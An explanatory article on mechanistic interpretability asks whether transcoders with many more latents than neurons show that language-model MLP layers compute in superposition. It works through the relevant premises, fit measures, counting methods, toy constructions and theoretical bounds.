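# Do wide transcoders show that MLP layers compute in superposition?

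## Transcoders, neurons and two meanings of superposition

A transcoder is a neural network that researchers train to imitate one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a language model in a form that is easier to interpret. Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a trained network produce its behaviour. A transcoder often has many times more hidden units than the MLP layer, although only a few are active at once, and researchers disagree about what the extra units mean. Some think the layer computes more functions than it has units. Others attribute the extra units to how the layer stores its results, or to how researchers train transcoders.

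### The MLP layer and its neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries each token along as a vector, a list of numbers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector and does not replace it. Most current models are transformers, stacks of blocks in which an attention layer moves information between tokens and an MLP layer then works on each token's vector separately. The plain MLP layer, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, takes as the baseline, consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them:

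$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$$

A neuron is a hidden unit of this layer. Its reading direction is a row of $W_1$, and its writing direction is a column of $W_2$. If the input lies far enough along the reading direction, the neuron activates and adds a multiple of its writing direction to the output; otherwise it adds nothing. In the model Shazeer used for his tests, the vector has 768 dimensions and the layer has 3,072 neurons, or four per dimension.

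Many newer models use gated neurons, which have two reading directions. In the variant known as SwiGLU, the activation of a neuron is

$$a(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

and the layer adds $a(x)\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. All 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined have gated neurons, among them models of the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They invite the reader to imagine a neuron whose gate direction stands for "a verb comes next" and whose input and output directions both stand for the word "review". When a verb is likely, this neuron amplifies whatever the vector already holds along the "review" direction, upwards if the value there is positive and downwards if it is negative.

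Gating complicates any count of neurons. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the layer the same size. A gated layer therefore has fewer neurons than an ungated layer of equal size, and each one computes more. A gated neuron can also have a strongly negative activation, which a ReLU unit cannot. The hidden units of an ordinary transcoder are never negative, so copying one gated neuron over its full range takes at least two of them.

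### How a transcoder works

A transcoder reads the same input $x$ as the MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are the activations of the transcoder's hidden units. The usual name for these units is latents, which keeps them apart from the neurons of the original layer. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which sets when and how strongly it is active, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion. The whole set of latents is a dictionary. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimises

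$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the imitation. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the transcoder sparser and less accurate.

With a ReLU, a transcoder has the same formula as a plain MLP layer, so Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe transcoders as "sparse, extra-wide MLPs". The training loss doesn't include the layer's neurons, although the similarity makes it tempting to compare the number of latents with the number of neurons. Training compares the transcoder's outputs with the layer's, and any set of latents can achieve a low loss if it gives the right outputs with few latents active.

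The penalty on the sum of activations rewards small activations as well as few, a side effect that two variants avoid. A TopK transcoder keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that have 131,072 latents and keep 128. A JumpReLU transcoder gives each latent its own learned threshold. The latent keeps its value above the threshold and is zero below it. The penalty can then apply directly to the number of active latents, although training has to approximate the gradient because a count changes only in jumps. Both variants are in current use, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses both in its experiments.

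The sparse autoencoder (SAE), an older tool, has the same two matrices and is also pushed towards sparsity, but it reconstructs the same activations it reads. An SAE on an MLP layer's output can split that output into sparse parts, but it doesn't show how the layer computed those parts from its input. A transcoder's encoder vectors lie in the layer's input space and its decoder vectors lie in the output space, so each latent pairs a condition on the input with an effect on the output. Unlike an SAE, which describes a representation, a transcoder is therefore a candidate description of the layer's computation.

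### Where transcoders came from

Such proposals date from 2023 or earlier. A short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) considered dictionaries that use activations at one point in a model to predict activations at a later point. One of its three variants predicted the MLP layer's output from the residual stream before the layer, as transcoders do now. The researchers could not yet tell whether this variant's latents were better or worse than those of an SAE.

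*sparse mlp distillation*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate attempt on a very small model trained on children's stories. Its author trained a sparse MLP with four times as many hidden units as the original, reasoning that two MLPs with the same input-output behaviour probably do the same thing with the same features. About 29% of the latents, or roughly one per original neuron, had a decoder vector almost parallel to some neuron's writing direction. However, their encoder vectors matched the neurons' reading directions only loosely (the average cosine similarity was 0.15, where 1 means parallel). They therefore fall short of what the later literature calls neuron features, which are latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. The other latents were sparser and easier to interpret, but the sparse MLP's reconstruction error was more than three times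 that of an SAE.

The premise of that experiment is open to doubt, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it works by the same mechanism as the layer it replaces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), ranks this above functional substitution, in which the model behaves as before with the replacement in place. For mechanistic faithfulness, it also requires that the account predict the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

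What made transcoders popular was circuit analysis, the search for the small part of a model that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues explain the difficulty with SAEs. A typical SAE feature is a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a path traced back through the MLP layer either becomes unmanageably large or holds only for the input at hand. With transcoders the path is short. Suppose that latent $i$ at one layer has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and that latent $j$ at a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is then

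$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The first factor changes with the text, while the second depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once for all inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that this second factor is a property of the transcoders, and is informative about the model only as far as the transcoders approximate the layers well.

Some later work uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the input of one MLP layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets out the notation. Other work, such as the circuit experiments in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), uses one transcoder per layer. Per-layer transcoders allow a cleaner comparison with neurons because each dictionary corresponds to a single MLP layer.

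### Measuring a transcoder

Four quantities recur in the experiments. The first, L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. In a TopK transcoder, L0 is fixed at $k$ or slightly below. With a penalty, it depends on $\lambda$, and researchers have to measure it.

The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, measures the fit. It is the squared error of the transcoder divided by the variance of the layer's output:

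$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $y$ is the layer's true output and $\bar{y}$ is its average. An FVU of 0 means the transcoder imitates the layer perfectly, and an FVU of 1 means it does no better than always predicting the average output. More active latents generally allow a better fit, so an FVU means little without the L0 at which the transcoder achieved it.

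To measure replacement loss, researchers run the language model with the transcoder's output in place of the layer's and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. A commenter on *sparse mlp distillation* reports that, for the first MLP layer of a small four-layer model, the prediction loss was 1.13 with the original layer, 1.24 with a sparse, wide replacement and 3.72 with the layer's output set to zero, so the replacement recovered about 96% of what the layer contributes. FVU and replacement loss can give different results, because the output can vary a lot along a direction that matters little to the prediction.

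A layer's Jacobian at a given token is the matrix that describes how its output changes with small changes in its input. For a plain ReLU layer, it is the sum of $w_{\text{out}} w_{\text{in}}^{\top}$ over the active neurons, so it changes from token to token as neurons switch on and off. A transcoder's Jacobian has the same form, with active latents in place of active neurons. A transcoder with 128 active latents therefore responds to small changes along at most 128 independent directions, regardless of how many the layer itself responds along.

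### Storing and computing in superposition

The word "superposition" covers two claims about a network, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the first full account of what is now called representational superposition, in which a vector holds more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that corresponds to a direction in the vector space. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes several others appear weakly active. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, overlapping features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear readout can filter out most of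 the interference.

For example, five dimensions can store ten sparse bits if each axis carries two bits that point in opposite directions. The first axis then has the value $h_1 = b_1 - b_2$, and a ReLU readout recovers its bits as $b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$ and $b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1)$. This fails only when both bits on an axis are on, because they cancel and the readout gives zero for each. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each bit on an axis is on independently with probability $p$, the readout leaves a fraction $p/(1-p)$ of each bit's variance unexplained, or about 5% when $p$ is 0.05. The readout recovers the original ten bits with some errors, but it doesn't compute any new function of them.

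Now suppose the task is to compute, for every pair of bits, whether both are on. Ten bits have 45 pairs, so this takes 45 AND functions. The straightforward method uses a separate neuron for each, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1 + b_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both bits are on and 0 otherwise. Computation in superposition means obtaining the 45 answers from fewer than 45 neurons, each of which takes part in many ANDs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that this is possible for large numbers of sparse bits, using neurons that each respond to overlapping groups of bits. Ten bits are only an illustration, because the theorem concerns what happens as the number of bits grows. Elhage and colleagues had earlier trained small networks that computed absolute values in a similar way.

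The claim depends on two conditions. First, a linear map must be able to read the answers from the neurons. If a separate threshold could then be applied for every pair, the neurons would be unnecessary, because $b_1 + b_2$ already exceeds 1.5 exactly when both bits are on. Second, the answers must be allowed some error. A linear readout of all 45 ANDs cannot be exact with fewer than 45 neurons, because the 45 inputs with two bits on require 45 linearly independent outputs. Sparsity keeps the error tolerable, as it does in storage.

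A layer can represent its outputs in superposition without computing them in superposition. This happens, for example, when 45 neurons each compute one AND and write the results into a 20-dimensional vector. Something similar could happen in ordinary models. In Shazeer's plain layer, 3,072 neurons write into 768 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap even if each neuron computes exactly one useful function.

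The relevant measure for computation is therefore the expansion over neurons, which is the number of latents divided by the number of neurons in the imitated layer. Many papers instead give the size of a dictionary as a multiple of the model's dimension. For Shazeer's layer, a dictionary of four times the dimension has only one latent per neuron. Even a high expansion over neurons doesn't settle whether the layer computes in superposition, because dictionaries are prone to feature splitting, in which a single feature or function appears as several narrower latents. Wider dictionaries tend to split it into more of them.

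## What a large number of latents shows by itself

A transcoder with eight latents for every neuron looks like direct evidence that the layer does more than one job per neuron. Getting from that ratio to computation in superposition takes four premises:

1. The dictionary approximates the layer. On ordinary inputs its output is close to the layer's output, with few latents active.
2. The latents are distinct nonlinear functions of the input.
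3. The layer itself computes these functions.
4. There are more of them than the layer has neurons.

If all four premises are true, the layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Measurements of fit bear on premise 1, and the number of latents bears on premise 4. Neither provides much evidence about premises 2 and 3, which are the subject of most of the disagreement.

People who think that only the representation is in superposition deny premise 3. They hold that each neuron computes about one function, and that the latents pick out overlapping directions that the layer reads or writes rather than further computations. People who think that one computation has been split into many latents deny premise 2. If they are right, premise 4 may fail too, because merging the latents that do the same job could leave fewer latents than neurons. A third group traces the latents to the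 training method and data. They also deny premise 3, because they think the functions belong to the dictionary and that a different penalty, width or training text would have produced other functions with a similar fit. Nobody needs to reject premise 1 outright, although the size of the error limits how much anyone can conclude from it.

Premise 2 must require more than that the functions differ, because almost every layer computes infinitely many different functions of its input. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$, its output may vary as $a + b$ along one direction, as $a + 2b$ along another and as $a + 3b$ along a third. The claim is interesting only if each function is active on few inputs and accounts for a part of the output that the others do not.

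The functions also have to be nonlinear, and some latents may only help compute a linear one. Two ReLU latents can pass on a linear quantity $u$, since $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. If a layer acts partly as a linear map, a plain transcoder has to use latents for that part. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) includes transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models both with and without a skip connection, an extra term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ that carries the linear part directly from input to output. With the skip connection, the latents can be used for what the linear term cannot express.

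### Sizes and fits

The table compares the sizes of several transcoders with those of the layers they imitate. The neuron counts come from the models' published configurations. Dunefsky and colleagues used GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, which are small open models, for their evaluations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used the Qwen 3 transcoders in its experiments.

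| Model | Neurons per layer | Latents | Expansion over neurons | L0 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 24,576 | 8 | several | – |
| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8 | 44 (layer 15) | loss of 3.35 nats with the transcoder in place |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 65,536 | 8 | several | – |
| 18-layer model | not given | 10 million in 17 layers | unknown | 88 | about 11.5% error |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | not given | 30 million in all layers | unknown | 235 | 21.7% error |
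| Gemma 3 270M | 2,048 | 16,384 to 262,144 | 8 to 128 | 10 to 150 (targets) | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 16,384 to 262,144 | 0.8 to 12 | 10 to 150 (targets) | – |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 3,072 | 163,840 | 53 | – | – |
| Qwen 3 14B | 17,408 | 163,840 | 9.4 | – | – |

Researchers set the expansion, or number of latents per neuron, before training. Dunefsky and colleagues always used 32 latents per dimension of the model's vector. GPT-2 and Pythia layers have four neurons per dimension, so the expansion was always eight. The Qwen 3 transcoders all have the same number of latents, whatever the size of the model, so the expansion falls from 53 to about 9 as the layers get wider. The choice of one width for the whole family is a simpler explanation for this fall than a difference in how the models compute. If expansion measured how many functions a layer computes per neuron, the smallest Qwen model would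 compute nearly six times as many per neuron as the 14-billion-parameter one.

The Gemma 3 transcoders illustrate the same point within a single release. The widest transcoder for the smallest model has 128 latents per neuron, while the narrowest for the largest model has less than one. That narrow transcoder could not show a surplus however many functions the layer computed. Gemma and Qwen layers also have gated neurons, each of which takes at least two latents to copy, so up to two latents per neuron is not a surplus for these models.

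Researchers also choose how sparse the latents are. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials at that level gave interpretable results. They also raised the sparsity penalty for the wider Haiku dictionaries, since L0 otherwise grew with width. Their dictionaries had 300,000 to 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku.

The two Anthropic rows give counts of cross-layer latents, which do not belong to a single MLP layer. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete an analogy between capitals and countries. The per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all latents for Copenhagen, each passing the signal to the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with latents in the first layer that write to the later ones, so it needed fewer latents for the same behaviour. Dividing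 10 million by 17 gives about 590,000 latents per layer, but that number is therefore not comparable with the per-layer counts in the table.

### How far the fit supports the premises

Every transcoder in the table with a reported fit has some error. The percentages for the Anthropic models are normalised reconstruction errors, which are roughly equivalent to FVU. As the dictionaries grew, the error fell in both the 18-layer model, where L0 stayed roughly constant, and Haiku, where L0 also fell. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the remaining error to dictionaries that are still too small to hold a latent for every concept the model might know. If so, the true number of functions is higher than the table suggests. But the falling error doesn't establish this, because extra latents can also reduce the error by approximating the same functions more finely.

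Small errors in each layer add up when transcoders replace all the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model with its largest cross-layer transcoder, and the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since they included only those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

Pythia-410M had a loss of 3.35 nats with the transcoder (a nat is a unit of prediction loss based on the natural logarithm) and 3.36 with the SAE that Dunefsky and colleagues matched to it, which had an L0 of about 48. Across all three models, their transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at a given sparsity, although they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders. Premise 1 therefore holds about as well for transcoders as the equivalent claim does for SAEs.

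The same study offers some support for premise 2. A rater examined a shuffled mix of 50 random latents from the Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's inputs, without knowing which were which. The rater found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents, a possible pattern in 8 and none in 1. For the SAE, the numbers were 38, 8 and 4. So the latents are not arbitrary, but it is harder to say whether they are distinct. One latent in GPT-2 small is active on semicolons inside bracketed citations, such as those separating two authors' names and dates. Its meaning is obvious, but would be exactly the same if the latent were one slice of a broader function for semicolons or citations. Similarly, the latents that Ameisen and colleagues found for particular digit pairs in addition problems are easy to interpret, whether or not the model treats each pair separately.

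A case study on GPT-2 small comes closer to comparing latents with neurons. The prompts had the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 37. In the eleventh of the twelve MLP layers, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the latents or neurons whose activations varied most across such prompts and set the others to zero. When they kept fewer than 24, latents preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons, and matching a handful of latents took many more neurons. The full transcoder still performed worse than the original layer.

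This suggests that many neurons share in one function. Computation in superposition also requires the same neurons to share in many other functions. If fifty neurons together compared years and did nothing else, the layer would compute fewer functions than it has neurons, yet describing the task would still take fewer transcoder latents than neurons.

A good fit does little to support premise 3, because it does not guarantee mechanistic faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their transcoders by disturbing the vectors inside the original model and inside a version built from transcoders, then comparing how the disturbance spread. They added the transcoders' errors back in as constants so that both models started from the same state. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised error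 was already about 0.4, and the differences grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries fitted better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful on this test. If adding latents steadily uncovered the layer's own functions, one would expect fit and faithfulness to improve together.

### Adding latents without adding functions

Two constructions show why premise 1 and a count of latents prove nothing by themselves. Both start with a single ReLU neuron that has activation $a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)$ and adds $a(x)\,v$ to the output.

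The first is copying. Give the dictionary two latents, each with half the neuron's reading vector and half its bias, and let both write along $v$. Each has activation $\tfrac12 a(x)$, and together they add

$$\tfrac12 a(x)\,v + \tfrac12 a(x)\,v = a(x)\,v$$

Two latents at half strength give the same output as one at full strength. The L1 penalty, which sums the activations, is also the same, because $\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 a = a$. This also holds for a hundred latents at one hundredth of the strength, so one neuron can be split into any number of latents without changing the original transcoder loss.

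Newer penalties discourage this because copying raises the number of active latents. A TopK transcoder would waste some of its $k$ active latents on the copies. Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty proportional to $\tanh(c\,\lVert d\rVert\,z)$ for a latent with activation $z$ and decoder vector $d$, where $c$ is a constant. This curve flattens as $z$ grows, so splitting one latent's activation between two copies increases the total penalty. When $c\,\lVert d\rVert\,z = 2$, for example, the penalty is proportional to $\tanh 2 \approx 0.96$ for a single latent and $2\tanh 1 \approx 1.52$ for two half-strength copies.

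None of these penalties stops the other construction, which divides the neuron's contexts among several latents. Imagine that the neuron is active in French, German and Italian text, and that the input vector marks the language: for each language $i$ there is a direction $u_i$ such that $u_i\cdot x$ is 1 in that language and 0 in the other two. Choose a number $M$ larger than $w\cdot x + b$ ever gets, and define one latent per language:

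$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w\cdot x + b - M(1 - u_i\cdot x)\big)$$

In French text, the term with $M$ is zero for the French latent, so its activation equals the neuron's. The German and Italian latents each have $M$ subtracted and stay at zero. If all three write along $v$, the output matches the neuron's on every token. Exactly one latent is active wherever the neuron was active, so L0 and the L1 and tanh penalties are unchanged. The dictionary now has three latents, each with its own clear meaning, for one neuron whose activation doesn't depend on the language.

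Suppose we apply this to an imaginary ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons, each of which computes one useful function. Dividing every neuron among eight contexts gives a transcoder with 24,576 latents, the same width as the GPT-2 small transcoder in the table, and an FVU of zero. It fits better than any real transcoder and has eight times as many latents as the layer has neurons, yet by construction the layer computes only one function per neuron.

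The imaginary dictionary has as many active latents as the layer has active neurons, whereas real transcoders are much sparser than the layers they approximate. The Pythia-410M transcoder used about 44 latents per token to approximate a layer of 4,096 neurons, and Dunefsky and colleagues describe such layers as densely active. Dividing up neurons cannot explain this sparsity, which makes it a better starting point than width for arguing that the layer computes in superposition. But the number of latents still doesn't show this by itself, because a latent that sums up the work of many neurons can be divided among contexts in the same way as a single neuron.

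### Counting latents by their use

Raw width includes latents that do nothing, so a better measure counts only live latents, those active at least once in a large sample of text. Removing the others would change no output in the sample. The count depends on the sample size, because a short sample can miss rarely active latents. If latent $i$ is active on a fraction $f_i$ of tokens, these fractions add up to L0, so their average is L0 divided by the number of latents. For the Gemma 3 transcoders with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 100, the average latent is active on about one token in 164. With 262,144 latents and a target of 10, it is active on about one in 26,000, or about four times in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

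A frequency-weighted count reduces the influence of rare latents. One version is the smallest number of latents that together account for 90% of all activations. If one latent is active on 900 tokens and a hundred others are active on one token each, the live count is 101 and the weighted count is 1.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a smoother measure, which they developed for SAEs. It starts from each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation, added up over all latents and all tokens in a sample. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

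$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If $n$ latents have equal shares, $F$ equals $n$. If one latent has nearly all the activation, $F$ is close to 1.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and its transcoder has five live latents, with shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy is about 1.26, so the effective count $F$ is about 3.5, which is below the number of neurons even though the live count is above it. If the first latent is divided among four contexts so that each part has a share of 0.1, the output, L0 and L1 penalty stay the same, but $F$ rises to about 6.2. Replacing the first latent with two half-strength copies would instead raise $F$ to about 4.7. In general, dividing every latent into $m$ equal parts adds $\ln m$ to the entropy and so multiplies $F$ by $m$. The measure therefore corrects for latents that hardly matter but does not address premise 2.

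$F$ can also be too low. If one latent has half of the total activation and 1,000 rare ones share the other half equally, $F$ is about 63. That may be a fair figure if the rare latents are duplicates or noise. But computation in superposition works only for functions that are rarely active, so the rare latents could equally be a thousand real functions, most of which $F$ would leave out. Training choices also affect $F$. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that are active very often, which tends to spread activation more evenly and so raise $F$ without any change in the layer.

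Bereska and colleagues tested their measure on 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 features through five neurons. The estimates from SAEs correlated strongly (0.94) with independent values computed from the networks' weights. They also looked for feature splitting in a network with 64 hidden neurons that solves several small parity problems, which ask whether the sum of a set of bits is odd or even. As they widened the dictionary from half to 16 times the number of neurons, $F$ levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept growing, which they attribute to splitting, and with a very strong one the features disappeared. A plateau is better evidence than a single count, and it would be better still if the same latents came back across widths and random seeds. But whether a plateau appears depends on the penalty the researcher chooses.

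Bereska and colleagues report 21,000 active SAE latents at one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, but only 5,600 effective features. A plot in the same paper shows about 10,000 effective features for that layer, or 20 times the number of "neurons", which is correct only if "neurons" means the 512 dimensions of the model's vector. The layer has 2,048 hidden neurons, so the ratio of effective features to neurons is about 2.7 with the lower figure and 4.9 with the higher. Because an SAE describes a representation, neither ratio measures how many functions the layer computes. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure to compare networks under identical settings, and advise against reading it as a literal number of features.

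These counts all lack a rule for deciding which latents to merge. Copies are fairly easy to spot because they are always active together, but a search for latents that occur together misses those that divide up one function's contexts, since they are never active together. Bereska and colleagues tried to find redundant latents from the eigenvalues of a co-occurrence matrix, but abandoned this method because the rank of such a matrix cannot exceed the number of neurons. The method could not have shown more features than neurons in any network, even one that had them.

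## The view that neurons jointly compute many more functions than their number

People who accept premise 3 think the layer itself computes the functions that the transcoder's latents stand for. They have to explain how the layer could do this without a neuron for each function. Theorists have worked out one way in enough detail to work through a numerical example.

### Eight names and six neurons

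The post *Computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that recognises eight athletes. The input is a first name and a last name, with a separate bit for each name. Each of the six neurons covers a group of four athletes. The neuron adds the bits for their first and last names and subtracts 1, so it activates only when both names come from its group. Every athlete belongs to exactly three groups.

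"Peyton Manning" activates neurons 1, 3 and 5, so their average activation is 1. "Peyton Ruth" combines the names of Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth, who are both in groups 1 and 3, so it activates neurons 1 and 3. The average over neurons 1, 3 and 5 is 2/3, although it should be 0. "Babe Jordan" activates no neurons.

Six neurons can test for eight name pairs because each neuron takes part in four of the tests. The advantage grows with the number of athletes, and 64 athletes need only 12 neurons. The drawback is interference, since a wrong pair can score 2/3 when a right one scores 1. Averaging over more neurons with less overlap would widen the margin between right and wrong pairs.

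### Sharing neurons at random

Hänni and colleagues let chance choose the groups. Each neuron reads each input bit with probability $p$, gives every bit it reads a weight of 1, and has a bias of −1:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k \in S_i} b_k - 1\Big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of bits that neuron $i$ reads. The neuron's activation is 0 if at most one of these bits is on and 1 if exactly two are. To find the AND of bits $k$ and $l$, one averages the activations of all neurons that read both.

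Suppose there are 1,000 bits and 10,000 neurons, and $p$ is 0.05. Each neuron reads about 50 bits, and any two bits share about $10{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 25$ neurons. The bits form 499,500 pairs, so the layer has to provide about 50 ANDs per neuron. The table gives the average readout for a pair when 3 or 21 of the 1,000 bits are on.

| Bits of the pair that are on | Correct answer | Readout, 3 bits on in total | Readout, 21 bits on in total |
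|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| One | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.007 | 0.39 |

Most of the interference comes from pairs with one bit on. That bit cancels the bias, so each other active bit the neuron reads raises its activation by 1. With $s$ bits on in total, the average error is $(s-1)p$. When neither bit of the pair is on, a neuron activates only if it reads at least two other active bits, which is much rarer.

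With three bits on, the readout for a half-active pair is typically within about 0.06 of its average, because it combines about 25 neurons. A threshold of one half then gives the right answer for nearly every pair. With 21 bits on, the average readout for a half-active pair is the same as for a true AND, and the scheme fails, so it needs sparse inputs.

Adding neurons also reduces interference, but slowly. For every pair to keep sharing 25 neurons, $p$ must equal $5/\sqrt{n}$ in a layer of $n$ neurons, so halving the interference takes four times as many neurons.

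So far each bit has had its own direction in the input. In a language model the input bits may themselves be in superposition, which adds noise. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the noise in reading a single bit at about $\sqrt{s/D}$ when $s$ bits are on and the vector has $D$ dimensions. With three bits on and 2,500 dimensions, that is about 0.035. A neuron that reads 50 bits picks up about seven times as much, or 0.24. The paper studies a case without this problem, in which every AND has its own threshold unit. If few of the $m$ bits are on, the vector then needs only 2 to 16 times $s \ln m$ dimensions, depending on the accuracy required and whether the threshold is tuned. Storing the bits in superposition is less demanding than using each neuron to compute several functions.

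### What a transcoder would find in such a layer

If a neuron reads zero, one or two active bits, its activation is 0, 0 or 1. These are also the numbers of active pairs among its bits. Its activation is therefore a sum of ANDs, except when it reads three or more active bits. If $w_i$ is the neuron's writing direction, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_i a_i w_i \;\approx\; \sum_{k<l} (b_k \wedge b_l)\, d_{kl}, \qquad d_{kl} = \sum_{i\,:\,k,l \in S_i} w_i$$

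The right-hand side has the form of a transcoder with one latent per pair of bits. Each latent's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_k + b_l - 1)$, and its decoder vector is the sum of the writing directions of the 25 or so neurons that read both bits. When three bits are on, about 73 of the 10,000 neurons are active, but only three latents are. The approximation is wrong for the one or two neurons that read all three bits, where the activation is 2 and the sum of ANDs is 3.

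A sparsity penalty would favour three latents over 73 neurons, which would push training towards finding the ANDs. This could explain why a transcoder for Pythia-410M can use about 44 latents per token to imitate a densely active layer. A complete dictionary for the example would have 499,500 latents, one for each pair. If only 50,000 of the pairs appeared in text, 50,000 live latents would be enough, or five per neuron.

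These latents would not resemble individual neurons, so none would count as a neuron feature. If the bits' directions are orthogonal to each other, and the neurons' output directions are too, a latent's encoder vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the reading direction of each neuron it draws on, and its decoder vector has about the same similarity with each of those neurons' writing directions.

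However, the derivation works for any writing directions, including ones that no later layer uses. One could equally say that each neuron computes a single function, "at least two of its 50 bits are on", and that the transcoder has split that function into pairs. The case for computation in superposition also requires that training has arranged the writing directions so that particular pairs have their own useful effects. Being able to read off the ANDs doesn't establish this, since Hänni and colleagues prove that they can also be read off from wide layers with random weights.

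### How many functions would fit

The table gives the number of neurons needed for several tasks, ignoring constants. The first three results are from Hänni and colleagues, and the last two are from Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024).

| Task | Conditions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs of $m$ bits, each bit given separately | one layer, fixed number of bits on, error at most $\varepsilon$ | $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$ is enough |
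| The same, with the input bits in superposition | the same | $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, up to logarithms |
| A deep circuit of $m$ gates per layer | at most $s$ gates on in each layer, a few inputs excepted | $m^{2/3}s^2$ is enough, up to logarithms |
| Any chosen list of $F$ ANDs | at most two bits on, a fixed number of layers | $\sqrt{F}\log F$ is enough |
| The same | a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight | at least $\sqrt{F \log F}$ |

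The results for all pairs hold for every pair and every sufficiently sparse input, provided that $m$ is large enough. This strict guarantee requires many neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million bits, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a layer of realistic size. The example with 10,000 neurons needs far fewer because it allows occasional wrong answers.

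Adler and Shavit obtain their lower bound by counting. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute $F$ ANDs and output them in any order, with only the weights determining which order. There are $F!$ orders, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 F!$ bits, or roughly $F \log_2 F$. A network with a few $n \times n$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of $n^2$ bits, so it can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ functions. The bound still applies if the network gets a fixed share of the test inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half.

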